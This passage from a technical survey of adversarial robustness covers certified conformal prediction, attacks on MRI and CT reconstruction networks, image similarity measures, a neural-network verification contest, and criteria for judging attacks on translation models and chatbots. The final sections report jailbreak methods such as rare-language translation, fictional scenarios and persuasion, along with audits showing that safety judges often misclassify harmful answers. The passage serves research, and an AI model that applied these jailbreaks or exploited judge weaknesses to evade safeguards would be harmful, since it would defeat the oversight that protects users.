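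The team tested the method on 500 photographs from VOC 2007, which has 20 kinds of object. With three labels returned per image and perturbations up to 0.5, the guarantee covered 66.4% of the true labels on average, compared with 51.6% for separate certificates. The method guaranteed that 31.3% of the returned labels were true, just under one per image.

The certificate guarantees a minimum number of true labels in the output, but not which ones. If it guarantees that at least one of "person" and "traffic cone" stays, an attacker could still remove "person". Returning more labels raises the guaranteed share of true labels, up to 100% when the model returns all 20, but for an image with two true labels, 18 of those 20 would be wrong.

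### Conformal prediction

A fixed k gives an easy photo too many labels and a hard one perhaps too few. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that goes back to Vladimir Vovk and coauthors, lets the number vary and aims for a chosen coverage, the rate at which the set contains the truth. (Hashemi and colleagues used a version of it for masks under random perturbations.) It works with any model:

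1. Choose a score for how well a label fits an input. The simplest is the probability that the model gives the label.
2. Take labelled examples that the model was not trained on, and compute the score of each one's true label. Suppose nine photos give 0.97, 0.93, 0.90, 0.84, 0.76, 0.68, 0.55, 0.35 and 0.12.
3. For a coverage of 1 − α with n examples, use the score in position α(n + 1), counting from the lowest, as the threshold. For 80% coverage this is position 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the threshold is 0.35.
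4. For a new input, return every label that scores at least as high as the threshold. If a new photo gets cat 0.50, dog 0.38, fox 0.09 and rabbit 0.03, the set is {cat, dog}.

The new photo's true label also has a score, though nobody knows which of the photo's scores it is. If the photo comes from the same source as the other nine, this score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It falls below the threshold only if it takes one of the bottom two places, which has a probability of 20%. This holds even if the model is inaccurate, but a poor model returns larger sets.

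### How an attack breaks coverage

An attacker lowers the true label's score on the new photo, while the calibration scores still come from clean photos. Suppose the photo shows a dog, and a perturbation changes the scores to cat 0.60 and dog 0.30. The set is now {cat}, which omits the true label. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025), in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, report that very small perturbations reduced the coverage of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier to nearly zero.

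Robust versions replace each score with a certified worst-case bound. Suppose a certificate guarantees that no allowed perturbation can move any score by more than 0.10. When the dog's score is 0.30, its clean score may have been as high as 0.40, so the system compares 0.40 with the threshold of 0.35 and puts the dog back in the set. This is the same as lowering the threshold to 0.25. Coverage under attack is again at least 80%, because any clean score of at least 0.35 stays at or above 0.25 after the attack. Lowering the calibration scores instead has the same effect.

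The sets get larger even when nobody attacks. A clean photo with scores of 0.45 for cat, 0.27 for dog, 0.26 for fox and 0.02 for rabbit now gets three labels instead of one. If the certificate only guaranteed that scores move by at most 0.35, the threshold would fall to zero and every set would contain every label.

The first robust method, which Gendler and coauthors published in 2021, ran into this problem. It averaged scores over noisy copies but ignored the error in estimating an average from a finite sample. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) accounts for this error, and with that correction the original method returned every label. The paper's improved versions made the sets up to 16.9 times smaller on ImageNet, but that still left about 59 of the 1,000 labels.

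### Fewer runs and smaller sets

Three methods from 2025 reduce the computation in different ways. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski replace the score with a yes-or-no test, in which a label enters the set if its score reaches some level on at least, say, 60% of the noisy copies. Calibration determines the level. With σ = 0.5, a perturbation of length 0.25 can reduce a share of 60% to no less than 40%, so accepting labels that reach the level on at least 40% of the copies preserves the coverage. This calculation is done once for the whole system, whereas earlier methods needed a bound for every calibration or test image. About 150 noisy copies were enough on CIFAR-10, while CAS, the method from *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024), produced sharply larger sets with fewer than 2,000 copies.

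Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, run the model on a single noisy copy of each image. Whether the set contains the truth is itself a yes-or-no question that depends on the noise, so they apply the smoothing bound to the coverage. To have 90% left after a perturbation of length 0.25 at σ = 0.5, they calibrate for

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) + 0.25/0.5) = 96.3%.

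Some images have a lower chance of coverage than others and lose more of it under attack. The proof still works because the bound is a convex function of that chance, so the average of the bounds over all images is at least the bound at the average chance.

The third method, from *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (Massena, Andéol and colleagues, 2025), uses a network whose outputs can change no more than its input does, and adds no noise. The score therefore changes by at most ε/(4T), where the setting T controls how steeply the score rises. With ε = 0.02 and T = 0.05, this limit would be 0.10, as in the example above.

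All the results below are for a target of 90% coverage under attack:

| Images | Perturbation | Method | Runs per image | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 labels) | 0.25 | One noisy copy | 1 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | Single binary certificate | 50 | 5.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | Single binary certificate | 200 | 3.5 |
| ImageNet (1,000 labels) | 0.25 | One noisy copy | 1 | 34 |
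| ImageNet | 0.02 | Lipschitz-bounded network | 1 | 111 |
| ImageNet | 0.02 | CAS | 1,024 | 1,000 |

Measured coverage was 96% to 97% for the method that uses a single noisy copy and for the Lipschitz-bounded network, and 100% for CAS. Coverage well above the target means the sets are larger than they need to be for unattacked images. With a large model, the single-copy method processed 5,000 ImageNet images in under three minutes, while the binary certificate with 128 copies took almost six hours.

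With a single noisy copy, the same image can get a noticeably different set on each run, and the guarantee holds only on average over the noise. If the system reuses the same noise, an attacker can tailor the perturbation to it and break the coverage. The Lipschitz-bounded network avoids these problems, but its sets are about three times larger, even for perturbations less than a tenth as long.

Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, calibrate on attacked images instead of computing worst-case bounds. A stronger attack during calibration lowers the threshold and raises coverage. They aim to keep coverage within a tolerance band, such as 87% to 93%, over a range of attack strengths. The method gives no protection against attacks whose strength is outside that range, and their theory is an approximation for small perturbations.

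Another option is to keep the small ordinary sets and work out how far their coverage can fall. In the example with the threshold of 0.35, no allowed perturbation can remove a true label whose clean score is at least 0.45. Massena and colleagues count such cases in a separate labelled sample and use the count to derive a lower limit on coverage that holds for all attack sizes at once. They found that two earlier papers had mistakenly counted these cases in the same data used to set the threshold.

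### Attacks that make the set useless

An attacker can do harm by adding wrong labels to a prediction set, although most research on attacks against conformal prediction assumes that the attacker wants to remove the true label. Suppose a clean photo has the scores cat 0.34, dog 0.26, fox 0.22 and rabbit 0.18. With the robust threshold of 0.25, the set is {cat, dog}. A perturbation that moves every score to 0.25 stays within the limit of 0.10 and puts all four animals in the set. The coverage guarantee still holds because the set contains the true label, but the user learns nothing from it.

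Bao, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction*, designed an attack to enlarge the prediction sets. The attacker doesn't know the threshold, so the attack maximizes the number of labels that score at least as high as the true one. Because this count changes in jumps, the attack follows the gradient of a smooth approximation instead. If the attack succeeds completely, the true label ranks last, and any set that contains it also contains every other label. On three image datasets, the attack enlarged the sets more than earlier attacks did.

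Defences can also improve accuracy while making the sets larger. *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) compares ways of training on attacked images. Two refined methods raised accuracy under attack but often produced larger sets than the basic method.

Coverage alone therefore says little about usefulness. A system that returns all labels for nine images out of ten and none for the tenth has exactly 90% coverage, whatever the model or the attack. The results for the one-copy method on ImageNet show how the sets grow while the guarantee stays at 90%:

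| Perturbation | Coverage without attack | Average set size | Sets with at most five labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 92.1% | 14 | 43.0% |
| 0.25 | 96.4% | 34 | 28.8% |
| 0.50 | 98.9% | 98 | 16.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.8% | 275 | 6.3% |
| 1.00 | 100% | 1,000 | 0% |

The top-k results for radius 0.5 came from similar networks trained with noise. The top five labels were guaranteed to include the correct one for 62.8% of the images, whereas 90% coverage takes 98 labels on average.

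Average set size can also mislead. Zargarbashi and colleagues compare a system that always returns 100 labels with one that returns a single label for half of the images and all 1,000 for the rest. The second is more useful despite its larger average. They therefore also report the share of small sets and check that those sets contain the truth often enough. Even a small set can be useless if its labels call for opposite actions. A set of five harmless skin conditions is more useful to a doctor than the pair "harmless mole" and "melanoma".

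### Coverage is an average

A top-k certificate concerns one image and one named label, such as "dog". The operator can compute it without knowing whether "dog" is correct. A conformal guarantee concerns the true label, but only on average over inputs. Suppose a car takes 90% of its images by day and 10% at night. If the sets contain the true label for 98% of the day images and 18% of the night images, overall coverage is 90%, which satisfies a 90% guarantee.

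The robust guarantee has the same weakness, because it assumes that images arrive at random and that the attacker then perturbs them. An attacker who can choose the images may instead submit unaltered night scenes.

Coverage is also averaged over possible calibration samples, but an operator has only one. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) reports a test on images with mild motion blur in which one method averaged 90.7% coverage over 200 trials. Coverage reached the 90% target in only 74.5% of the trials, so about one operator in four would have fallen short. The paper also gives a method that meets the stricter requirement. Other work accepts an average guarantee to save computation, as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) does with its lower-compute certificates.

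Zargarbashi and colleagues extended their method to masks, guaranteeing a limit on the average share of an object's pixels that the mask misses. They set the limit at 15% for Cityscapes street scenes and perturbations up to 0.06. Pedestrians filled 1.6% of the average image, but the robust mask for "pedestrian" covered 25%, compared with 19% for the ordinary mask. The robust mask missed 11% of the pedestrian pixels on average, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points between images. This wide spread suggests that the mask missed almost nothing in most images and a large part of the pedestrians in a few.

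## When the output is an image, which changes count as damage?

Masks and prediction sets consist of labels, so a researcher can ask which label went wrong. An image consists of pixels, and the brightness of a single pixel hardly ever matters to anyone. Which changes do matter depends on what the image is for, and three common tasks have different standards:

- Reconstruction: a scanner measures a real object, and software computes an image from the measurements. The object has one true image, so an invented or missing detail is an error.
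- Enhancement: software sharpens, enlarges or cleans a picture. Many detailed pictures look the same once they are blurred or shrunk, so many outputs are acceptable.
- Generation: a model draws a picture from a text prompt. No true image exists, and any picture that fits the prompt will do.

A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner records the spatial frequencies of an image, and skipping some of them shortens the scan. There is one true image, but *On Hallucinations in Tomographic Image Reconstruction* points out that such sparse measurements generally do not determine it, even without noise. The software has to choose among the images that fit the measurements, using assumptions about what scans usually look like. According to the review *Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands*, this choice can add or remove realistic-looking details, and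 the risk grows as the scanner takes fewer measurements.

When an enhanced image is compared with a single reference, an output that is certainly wrong can score better than one that may be right. Suppose a blurred portrait contains a bright hair, one pixel wide, that is equally likely to lie in either of two neighbouring columns. If the hair has brightness 1 and the background 0, a sharp guess has a squared error of either 0 or 2 in each row, or 1 on average. Making both pixels half-bright always gives 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so the smear scores better. If error is measured from the nearest acceptable image instead, both sharp guesses have an error of 0 and only the smear counts as wrong. But if the same software enlarges a number plate so that someone can read it, only one plate is right, and the standard for reconstruction applies.

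### An erased tumour and a brighter picture

The Euclidean distance between two images is the square root of the summed squared differences between their pixels. Suppose a scan of 256 by 256 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, shows a tumour of 10 by 10 pixels that is 0.2 brighter than the tissue around it. Erasing the tumour moves the image by √100 × 0.2 = 2.0. Brightening every pixel by 2 of 255 levels moves the image about the same distance, because a difference that nobody would notice adds up over 65,536 pixels.

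Structural similarity (SSIM) is a common alternative that compares small windows of the two images. For each pair of windows it computes

(2μ₁μ₂ + c₁)(2σ₁₂ + c₂) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + c₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + c₂)),

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average brightnesses, σ₁² and σ₂² the variances, and σ₁₂ the covariance. The constants c₁ and c₂, usually 0.0001 and 0.0009 on this brightness scale, prevent division by zero. The score for the whole image is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1.

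Suppose one reconstruction erases the tumour, and another keeps it but makes every pixel brighter by 0.1. With windows of 11 by 11 pixels and an average brightness of 0.4 in each, the measures disagree about which is worse:

| Measure | Tumour erased | Every pixel brighter by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance (0 is best) | 2.0 | 25.6 |
| Structural similarity (1 is best) | at least 0.993 | 0.976 |
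| Total variation distance (0 is best) | 8 | 0 |
| Can a radiologist find the tumour? | no | yes |

Structural similarity barely changes when the tumour is missing because only 400 of the 60,516 windows touch it. Even if all 400 scored 0, the average would still be 0.993. The measure also depends on things that have no medical meaning. For example, the same brightening lowers a window's score to 0.01 in the black area around the patient's body. Total variation distance ranks the two images correctly, but it would also be large for faint grain spread over the whole picture.

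LPIPS, the learned perceptual distance, has no simple value here because it depends on a network's weights. It averages over positions too, which dilutes a change in a small area. It reflects how similar two images look to people, not whether a patient has a tumour.

In the fastMRI challenge, a competition for reconstructing MRI scans from a fraction of the usual measurements, the best networks scored highly on several measures of image quality. But Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021) point out in *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing* that all the participating networks failed to show a torn meniscus in one knee, an injury that may require surgery.

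Darestani and colleagues then tested whether methods that produce better images overall usually also recover small details better. In 22 knee scans, they measured each method's error only inside regions where experts had marked real abnormalities. The four methods ranked in the same order as they did by structural similarity on the whole image. This supports using the whole-image score to choose between methods, but it does not show that an abnormality will be visible whenever a patient's scan scores highly. No radiologist made a diagnosis from the reconstructions.

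In another test, they moved a bright 3-by-3-pixel square across an image and measured how well each method recovered it at every position. Each method had its own weak regions. Two methods, one trained and one classical, did worse in dark areas. An average over the image would hide these weak regions, which matter because a patient's lesion lies in only one place.

### Distances that a network computes

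A learned distance such as LPIPS compares images by their activations in a neural network. An attacker can follow the network's gradient to find a small change that drives apart the activations of two images that look the same, so that a harmless output is measured as damaged. The attacker can also look for a change that brings together the activations of images that look different, which hides real damage. This second attack also weakens certificates, because a proof that an output stays within some LPIPS distance of the clean output still allows images that look different but have similar activations.

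Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) demonstrated attacks on leading learned distances in *LipSim* and proposed a replacement with a guarantee. Their distance uses a network F whose features can move no farther than the image does. In its simplest form, such a distance is

D(I, J) = ‖F(I) − F(J)‖, with ‖F(I) − F(J)‖ ≤ ‖I − J‖.

Changing image I by a perturbation of length r then changes the distance D by at most r. Suppose a reference photo is at distance 3 from picture A and 5 from picture B. Any perturbation of the reference shorter than 1 keeps its distance to A below 4 and its distance to B above 4, so A remains closer.

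The same inequality limits how much weight D can give to a small but important change. Erasing the tumour moves the scan by a pixel distance of 2.0, so D cannot exceed 2.0 for this change, however serious it is. D can still rank the two reconstructions correctly if the network becomes less sensitive to brightness, but it would have to shrink the effect of the brighter picture by a factor of more than 12.8. A distance that reacts strongly to a few pixels has to be steep somewhere, and an attacker can exploit that.

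### Small changes in a scan and large changes in its reconstruction

Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, tested six networks, four for MRI and two for computed tomography (CT), which uses X-rays. Write A for the measurement process, so that a scan of image x yields the measurements Ax, and f for the network that turns measurements back into an image. The attack looks for a perturbation r that makes

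½‖f(A(x + r)) − p‖² − (λ/2)‖r‖²

as large as possible. The first term rewards damage to the reconstruction, and the second penalizes large perturbations, with λ setting the penalty. The reference p can be the true image x or the network's clean output f(Ax), so the same attack can measure either error or instability. The choice affects more than the score. For one MRI network, AUTOMAP, the two references led to visibly different kinds of artefact.

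Perturbations that people could hardly see caused severe artefacts in four of the networks. For one called Deep MRI, the team saved perturbations of three sizes. The largest distorted the image so badly that a doctor would reject it. The smallest was invisible, and the reconstruction it produced was wrong but looked like a possible scan. The output closer to the true image may therefore be more dangerous, since nobody would think of repeating the scan. In the AUTOMAP test, the team drew a small heart symbol into a brain scan. As the perturbation grew, the symbol gradually disappeared under noise that resembled an ordinary MRI artefact.

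A second test added playing-card symbols and the words "CAN U SEE IT", which the reconstruction should show. The correct output therefore changes with the input, and a network fails if its output stays too close to the old one. One CT network lost every added detail, which is not very surprising because it had trained only on images of ellipses. An MRI network blurred the details substantially. Deep MRI, which had done so badly under tiny perturbations, reproduced them well, although its training images contained no such symbols. A score that measured only sensitivity to tiny perturbations, or only lost detail, would therefore be misleading.

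The third test changed the number of measurements. Three of the networks produced worse images when they received more measurements than they had trained on, and another stopped improving, although more data should give a better image. Antun and colleagues did not estimate how often harmful perturbations arise by chance, which they write would take large statistical tests for each network.

### Are classical methods just as fragile?

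Before neural networks, the leading methods looked for an image that fits the measurements and is also simple in some mathematical sense, for example one with few edges. For images that really are this simple, and with suitable measurements, theory guarantees that

‖x − Rec(y)‖ ≤ C·η,

where Rec(y) is the reconstruction from measurements y, η is the size of the measurement error, and C is a constant. This is a certificate of correctness, because it bounds the distance to the true image. Antun and colleagues ran such methods on the perturbed scans, found them unaffected, and concluded that the instability came from deep learning. But they had computed the perturbations only against the networks. An attack designed for one system often does little to another, so the comparison favoured the classical methods.

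In *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020) compared the robustness of more than 25 networks with that of total-variation minimization, a classical method that prefers images with few edges. For each method, they searched for the measurement error of a fixed size that moved the reconstruction farthest from the true image. In every scenario, including real MRI data, at least one type of network was as robust as the classical method. The comparison favored the classical method, because they gave it the size of the error as a setting.

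They also found that training on noiseless measurements can make a network unstable, and that adding random noise during training is an effective remedy. They suggest that missing noise may explain some of the earlier failures. It cannot explain all of them, because AUTOMAP's training data did include noise. Genzel and colleagues claim only that fairly standard networks can be stable, not that every network is.

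Darestani and colleagues attacked four methods on ten knee scans with a quarter of the usual measurements. Two were trained networks, one (ConvDecoder) used a network's structure without any training, and one was a classical method based on sparsity, which looks for an image with a short description. They applied each perturbation to all four methods. Perturbations designed for the classical method damaged its reconstructions considerably but had only a mild effect on U-net, one of the trained networks, and those designed for U-net had only a mild effect on the classical method. This explains how Antun and colleagues could find the classical methods unaffected. The damage to the classical method doesn't contradict the theoretical guarantee, since real scans may not be simple enough for the theorem and the constant C may be large.

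The results do not support a ranking of the four methods, because a method that looks robust may only have been tested against a weaker attack. The review *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* (2024) likewise found no conclusive evidence that networks are more sensitive to worst-case perturbations than classical methods.

Some of the fragility comes from the measurements and would affect any method. Suppose the scans with and without the tumour differ by 2.0, but their measurements differ by only 0.1 because the scanner skipped most of the frequencies that show the tumour. A method that gets both images right must change its output by 20 times the change in its input. Limiting that factor to 5 makes the method more stable, but its two outputs can then differ by at most 0.5, so at least one is wrong by 0.75 or more.

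An MRI scanner is normally a closed system without an attacker, so Darestani and colleagues justify worst-case tests by pointing to errors that do occur, such as a failing coil or a patient who moves. They also tested less extreme changes, such as switching from one collection of knee scans to another or from knees to brains. All four methods lost a similar amount of quality, and the method that was best before the change was usually still best afterward.

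### Two runs that differ without an attack

Text-to-image models start from random noise and turn it into a picture step by step, guided by the prompt. The survey *Trustworthy Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) therefore describes such a model as a function from a prompt to a probability distribution over images. Running the same prompt twice gives two different pictures, and both may be fine. So the distance between the clean picture and the attacked one would be large even if the attacker had done nothing.

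The survey sets out four definitions of robustness that are common in research on other models. All of them presuppose a rule for when an altered input counts as a successful attack. Suppose the prompt is "a red car in front of a house", and the attacker may mistype one letter, which gives 200 possible prompts. An attack succeeds if more than half of the pictures lack a red car. Three of the 200 prompts have this effect, and the worst of them spoils 90% of the pictures:

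| Definition | Question | Answer in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | Does any attack within the limit succeed? | yes, so the model is not robust |
| Maximum radius | How far can the limit go before an attack succeeds? | zero typing errors |
| Maximum loss | How bad can the result get within the limit? | 90% of pictures lack the car |
| Probabilistic | What share of the alterations within the limit succeed? | 1.5% |

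For a company worried about careless typing, 1.5% is the relevant figure, but the 90% matters more when a user tries prompts until one works. Of the eight robustness studies in the survey's overview, seven search for failures and only one attempts verification.

The success rule in this example compares rates instead of individual pictures, which accounts for the randomness but requires many runs. If the car is missing from 10 of 100 pictures made with the clean prompt and 14 of 100 made with an altered one, the difference could easily be due to chance. With about 500 pictures per prompt, the same four-point difference would just reach the usual 5% significance level. Testing all 200 altered prompts also requires a correction for multiple tests, like the one for the millions of pixels in a mask.

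Another way is to fix the starting noise, so that each prompt always gives the same picture. The comparison is then exact, but it covers only that starting noise, and users normally get new noise on each run. It can also count harmless changes as damage, such as a house moving from the left to the right of the picture, so someone still has to decide what the picture must show.

### Checking the distance to a vehicle

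One benchmark in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), an annual contest for software that proves properties of networks, defines in advance which image changes count as damage. It uses small generative networks that draw the view from a car with another vehicle ahead. The generator takes the desired distance to that vehicle and four noise values that control the surroundings, and produces an image of 32 by 32 or 64 by 64 pixels. A second network, the discriminator, then estimates the distance from the image.

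In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the property to prove as follows. When all five inputs vary within small ranges, the estimated distance must stay within a slightly wider range around the centre of the desired distances. The verification software treats the two networks as one that takes five numbers and outputs a distance, so it doesn't need to measure similarity between images. The proof also accounts for randomness, because the noise values are inputs and it covers all of them within their ranges.

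The contest gives 10 points for each property that a tool correctly proves or refutes and deducts 150 for a wrong answer. A refutation requires a concrete input that violates the property. The figures for 2025 come from Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Both years had 21 properties, though the benchmark's name changed, so they were probably not the same ones:

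| Tool | Proved in 2025 | Refuted in 2025 | Proved in 2026 | Refuted in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 9 | 12 | 8 | 12 |
| Vibecheck | did not take part | did not take part | 8 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 9 | 12 | 8 | 11 |
| NeuralSAT | 9 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| NNV | 5 | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| nnenum | 7 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

The best tools proved or disproved nearly every property, even though the largest networks in the benchmark have 68 million parameters. The small number of inputs probably helps a great deal, because a tool can divide a five-dimensional region into pieces and check each one. This is infeasible for an image with thousands of independent pixels. More than half of the properties were false, so the estimated distance often leaves the permitted range even for small changes in the inputs.

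SobolBox, another tool, tries many inputs and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. In 2026 it received credit for 19 of the 21 answers but got two wrong, which left it with −110 points. It had found only 10 of the 12 known violations, so it probably reported that the other two properties held.

Because the output range is fixed, the property allows larger errors than it may seem to. Suppose the desired distance can vary from 19.5 to 20.5 metres, and the estimate has to stay between 19.4 and 20.6. If the generator receives 19.5 metres and the discriminator estimates 20.6, the property still holds despite an error of 1.1 metres. A stricter property would compare each estimate with the distance requested. Another benchmark in the competition makes this comparison possible by adding a connection that copies the inputs to the network's output.

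A proof also relies on the discriminator's output for the image. If the generator draws a smudge that the discriminator identifies as a vehicle 20 metres away, the property holds even though the image shows no vehicle. A refutation is also ambiguous, because the image may be right and the discriminator's output wrong. The discriminator also scores how real the image looks, but the property does not constrain that score.

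## When has an attack on a text model succeeded?

A translation, like a restored image, usually has a reference to compare it with, but many other translations may be just as good. A chatbot's answer often has no reference, so researchers ask a judge (a person or another model) whether the answer is harmful. In early work on translation models, researchers tried to avoid such judgments by using criteria that a program can check word by word.

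### Two strict criteria

Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018), in *Seq2Sick*, defined two such criteria for models that turn one text into another:

- No overlap: the new output must differ from the clean output at every position. The first word must differ from the first word, the second from the second, and so on.
- Keywords: the new output must contain every word on a list chosen by the attacker, at any position.

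Both are stricter than prediction change, which a single different article would satisfy. The team attacked an English–German translation model on 500 sentences with an average length of 11.5 words:

| Criterion | Success rate | Average number of input words changed |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | 89.4% | 3.5 |
| One keyword | 100.0% | 1.8 |
| Two keywords | 91.0% | 4.0 |
| Three keywords | 69.6% | 5.3 |

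The no-overlap criterion compares the words at each position and ignores meaning. An attack that changes the output from "The train leaves at noon" to "Today the train leaves at noon" counts as a success because every word moves by one place. An attack that changes it from "The patient is allergic to penicillin" to "The patient is not allergic to penicillin" counts as a failure because the first three words still match.

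One of the team's own examples, from an attack on a model that writes headlines for news reports, has the same problem. The report said that Slobodan Milošević had ordered most of his army units back to barracks and might avoid an attack by NATO. Changing one word of the report changed the headline from "milosevic orders army back to barracks" to "nato may not attack kosovo". The two headlines share no words, so the attack counted as a success, but the original report roughly supports both.

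Neither criterion accounts for how the attack changed the input. In one successful attack, "A child is splashing in the water" became "A children is unionists in the water", which has no correct translation. In another, the attacker wanted the words "police arrest" in a headline, and the altered report contained "detectives" and "apprehended", so the headline was partly faithful to the text the model received. Cheng and colleagues tested whether their altered news reports kept their meaning by using a sentiment classifier, whose output changed for only 2.2% of them. This is weak evidence that the meaning survived, since a sentence can become nonsense without becoming more positive or negative.

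### Same meaning in, different meaning out

Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, proposed a criterion that covers both sides. An attack on a translation model should keep the meaning of the input and destroy the meaning of the output. Let x be the original sentence, x′ the altered one, y a human translation of x, and f the model. They measure two things:

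- Source similarity, s(x, x′), says how much of the input's meaning survives, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- Relative target decrease, d, says how much worse the translation gets. If t(y, f(x)) is the similarity between the human translation and the model's clean output, then d = (t(y, f(x)) − t(y, f(x′))) / t(y, f(x)). If the translation did not get worse, d is 0.

The sum of the two is

S = s + d,

and the attack succeeds if S > 1. This is the same as d > 1 − s, so the output must have lost more than the input did. In the terms that Diochnos and colleagues used for classifiers, d is a corrupted-instance measure because y translates the original sentence. The source similarity checks whether y is still a fair standard for the altered one.

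Michel and colleagues compared three attacks that each changed up to three words per sentence. The results below are for a French–English Transformer (the type of neural network behind today's language models) that reads whole words:

| Allowed changes | Source similarity | Relative target decrease | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any word for any other | 0.732 | 0.247 | 0.98 |
| Only words that the model represents similarly | 0.779 | 0.186 | 0.96 |
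| Only misspellings, mostly swapped letters | 0.870 | 0.218 | 1.09 |

Unrestricted substitution damages the translation most, but it fails on average because it reduces the input's similarity by 27% and the output's by only 25%. Swapping letters reduces the input's similarity by 13% and the output's by 22%. It works well partly because this model has a fixed vocabulary of 40,000 words and treats every misspelling as an unknown word. Against a version of the model that processes pieces of words, the same attack had an S of 1.06.

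The threshold of 1 is easy to reach when the input hardly changes. If the source similarity is 0.98 and the translation gets 3% worse, S is 1.01 and the attack counts as a success, although few readers would notice the difference. An average S of 1.09 doesn't show how many sentences passed the threshold.

The criterion mattered in practice when the team trained models on attacked sentences. Each altered sentence kept its old translation as the right answer, which makes sense only if the meaning is unchanged. Training an older type of French–English network entirely on unrestricted substitutions lowered its score on normal text from 55.7 to 53.4 out of 100 and made it slightly more vulnerable to swapped letters. Training on swapped letters left the score at 55.6 and reduced the damage from swapped-letter attacks by a third.

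### Do similarity scores agree with people?

Both s and d depend on a score for how similar two sentences are. The team considered three:

- BLEU counts the words and short runs of words that two texts share and penalizes texts that are too short. It gives no credit for synonyms.
- METEOR first matches words between the texts, including synonyms and different forms of a word, and then scores the matches.
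- chrF counts shared runs of characters, so it gives partial credit for "walked" and "walking".

To see which score to trust, they asked people to rate 900 pairs of French sentences and 1,200 pairs of English ones. The scale ran from 0 (completely different or meaningless) to 5 (essentially the same meaning, both well formed). The French pairs compared original and altered inputs, and the English pairs compared human and machine translations. These are the correlations with the human ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement:

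| Score | French pairs | English pairs |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.586 | 0.497 |
| METEOR | 0.440 | 0.478 |
| BLEU | 0.415 | 0.357 |

Michel and colleagues chose chrF, which had the highest correlation in both languages, though its lead over METEOR in English could be due to chance. Its correlation of 0.586 with the French ratings means that it accounts for only about a third of their variation. For the pairs with swapped letters, the correlation fell to 0.383, so the score is least reliable for the one attack that passed the test.

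chrF may also favour swapped letters, since a misspelled word keeps most of its character runs. Michel and colleagues acknowledge this objection. With METEOR, the Czech and German inputs kept more of their similarity under substitutions of similar words than under swapped letters, though the French ones did not. Like a count of word edits, none of the three scores gives special weight to a lost "not".

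### When a judge decides

If someone asks a chatbot how to build a bomb, researchers have no reference answer to compare the reply with. An attack succeeds if it produces a reply in the set F of forbidden outputs, and such a reply is a failure of validity. In practice, the judge's verdicts define F.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured how much the choice of judge matters. They ran eight attacks on three small open models with 50 harmful requests, or 150 cases per attack, and compared three judges. The first was a keyword check that counts any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The second was a classifier trained on human preferences. The third was the language model Qwen3, which scored answers using StrongREJECT, a published rubric for answers to forbidden requests.

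| Attack | Keyword check | Classifier | Qwen3 with rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional scenarios | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation ranks first among the eight attacks under the first two judges and last under the third. The team read one model's final answers and found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English. Such answers pass the keyword check because they contain no refusal, but they give no help. For the fictional scenarios, the classifier found no successes and Qwen3 found 56. It is harder to say which judge was wrong here because the team had no human labels.

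### An audit of the judges

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares human ratings of 6,642 answers with the verdicts of four judges from the research literature: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and a classifier from the HarmBench test suite. The answers came from four open models given 100 harmful requests, both in plain form and through four attack methods. People rated the answers from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful.

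Judges had agreed well with people in earlier tests, but those tests did not include the kinds of answers that attacks produce. The audit distinguishes three shifts: attacks can distort an answer's style, each attacked model writes differently, and some harms, such as subtle propaganda, are harder to recognize than others.

In a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges did about as well as a coin flip on average. The HarmBench classifier correctly labeled 45% of one model's answers to plain requests and 58% of another's. A different threshold would not have helped much. For answers from Llama 3.1 8B, JailJudge scored a random harmful answer higher than a random harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

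This result is partly due to how the team selected the answers. To save effort, they had people label only answers that another judge, a model trained on the StrongREJECT rubric, had flagged as harmful. This removed the plain refusals that any judge would recognize. Suppose an attack produces 900 obvious refusals and 100 doubtful answers. A judge that gets all the refusals and half of the doubtful answers right is 95% accurate overall, but only 50% accurate on the doubtful answers alone. The poor results on requests that no attack had distorted also suggest that the selection mattered. But the doubtful answers determine the success rate, because a refusal that the judge recognizes never counts as a success.

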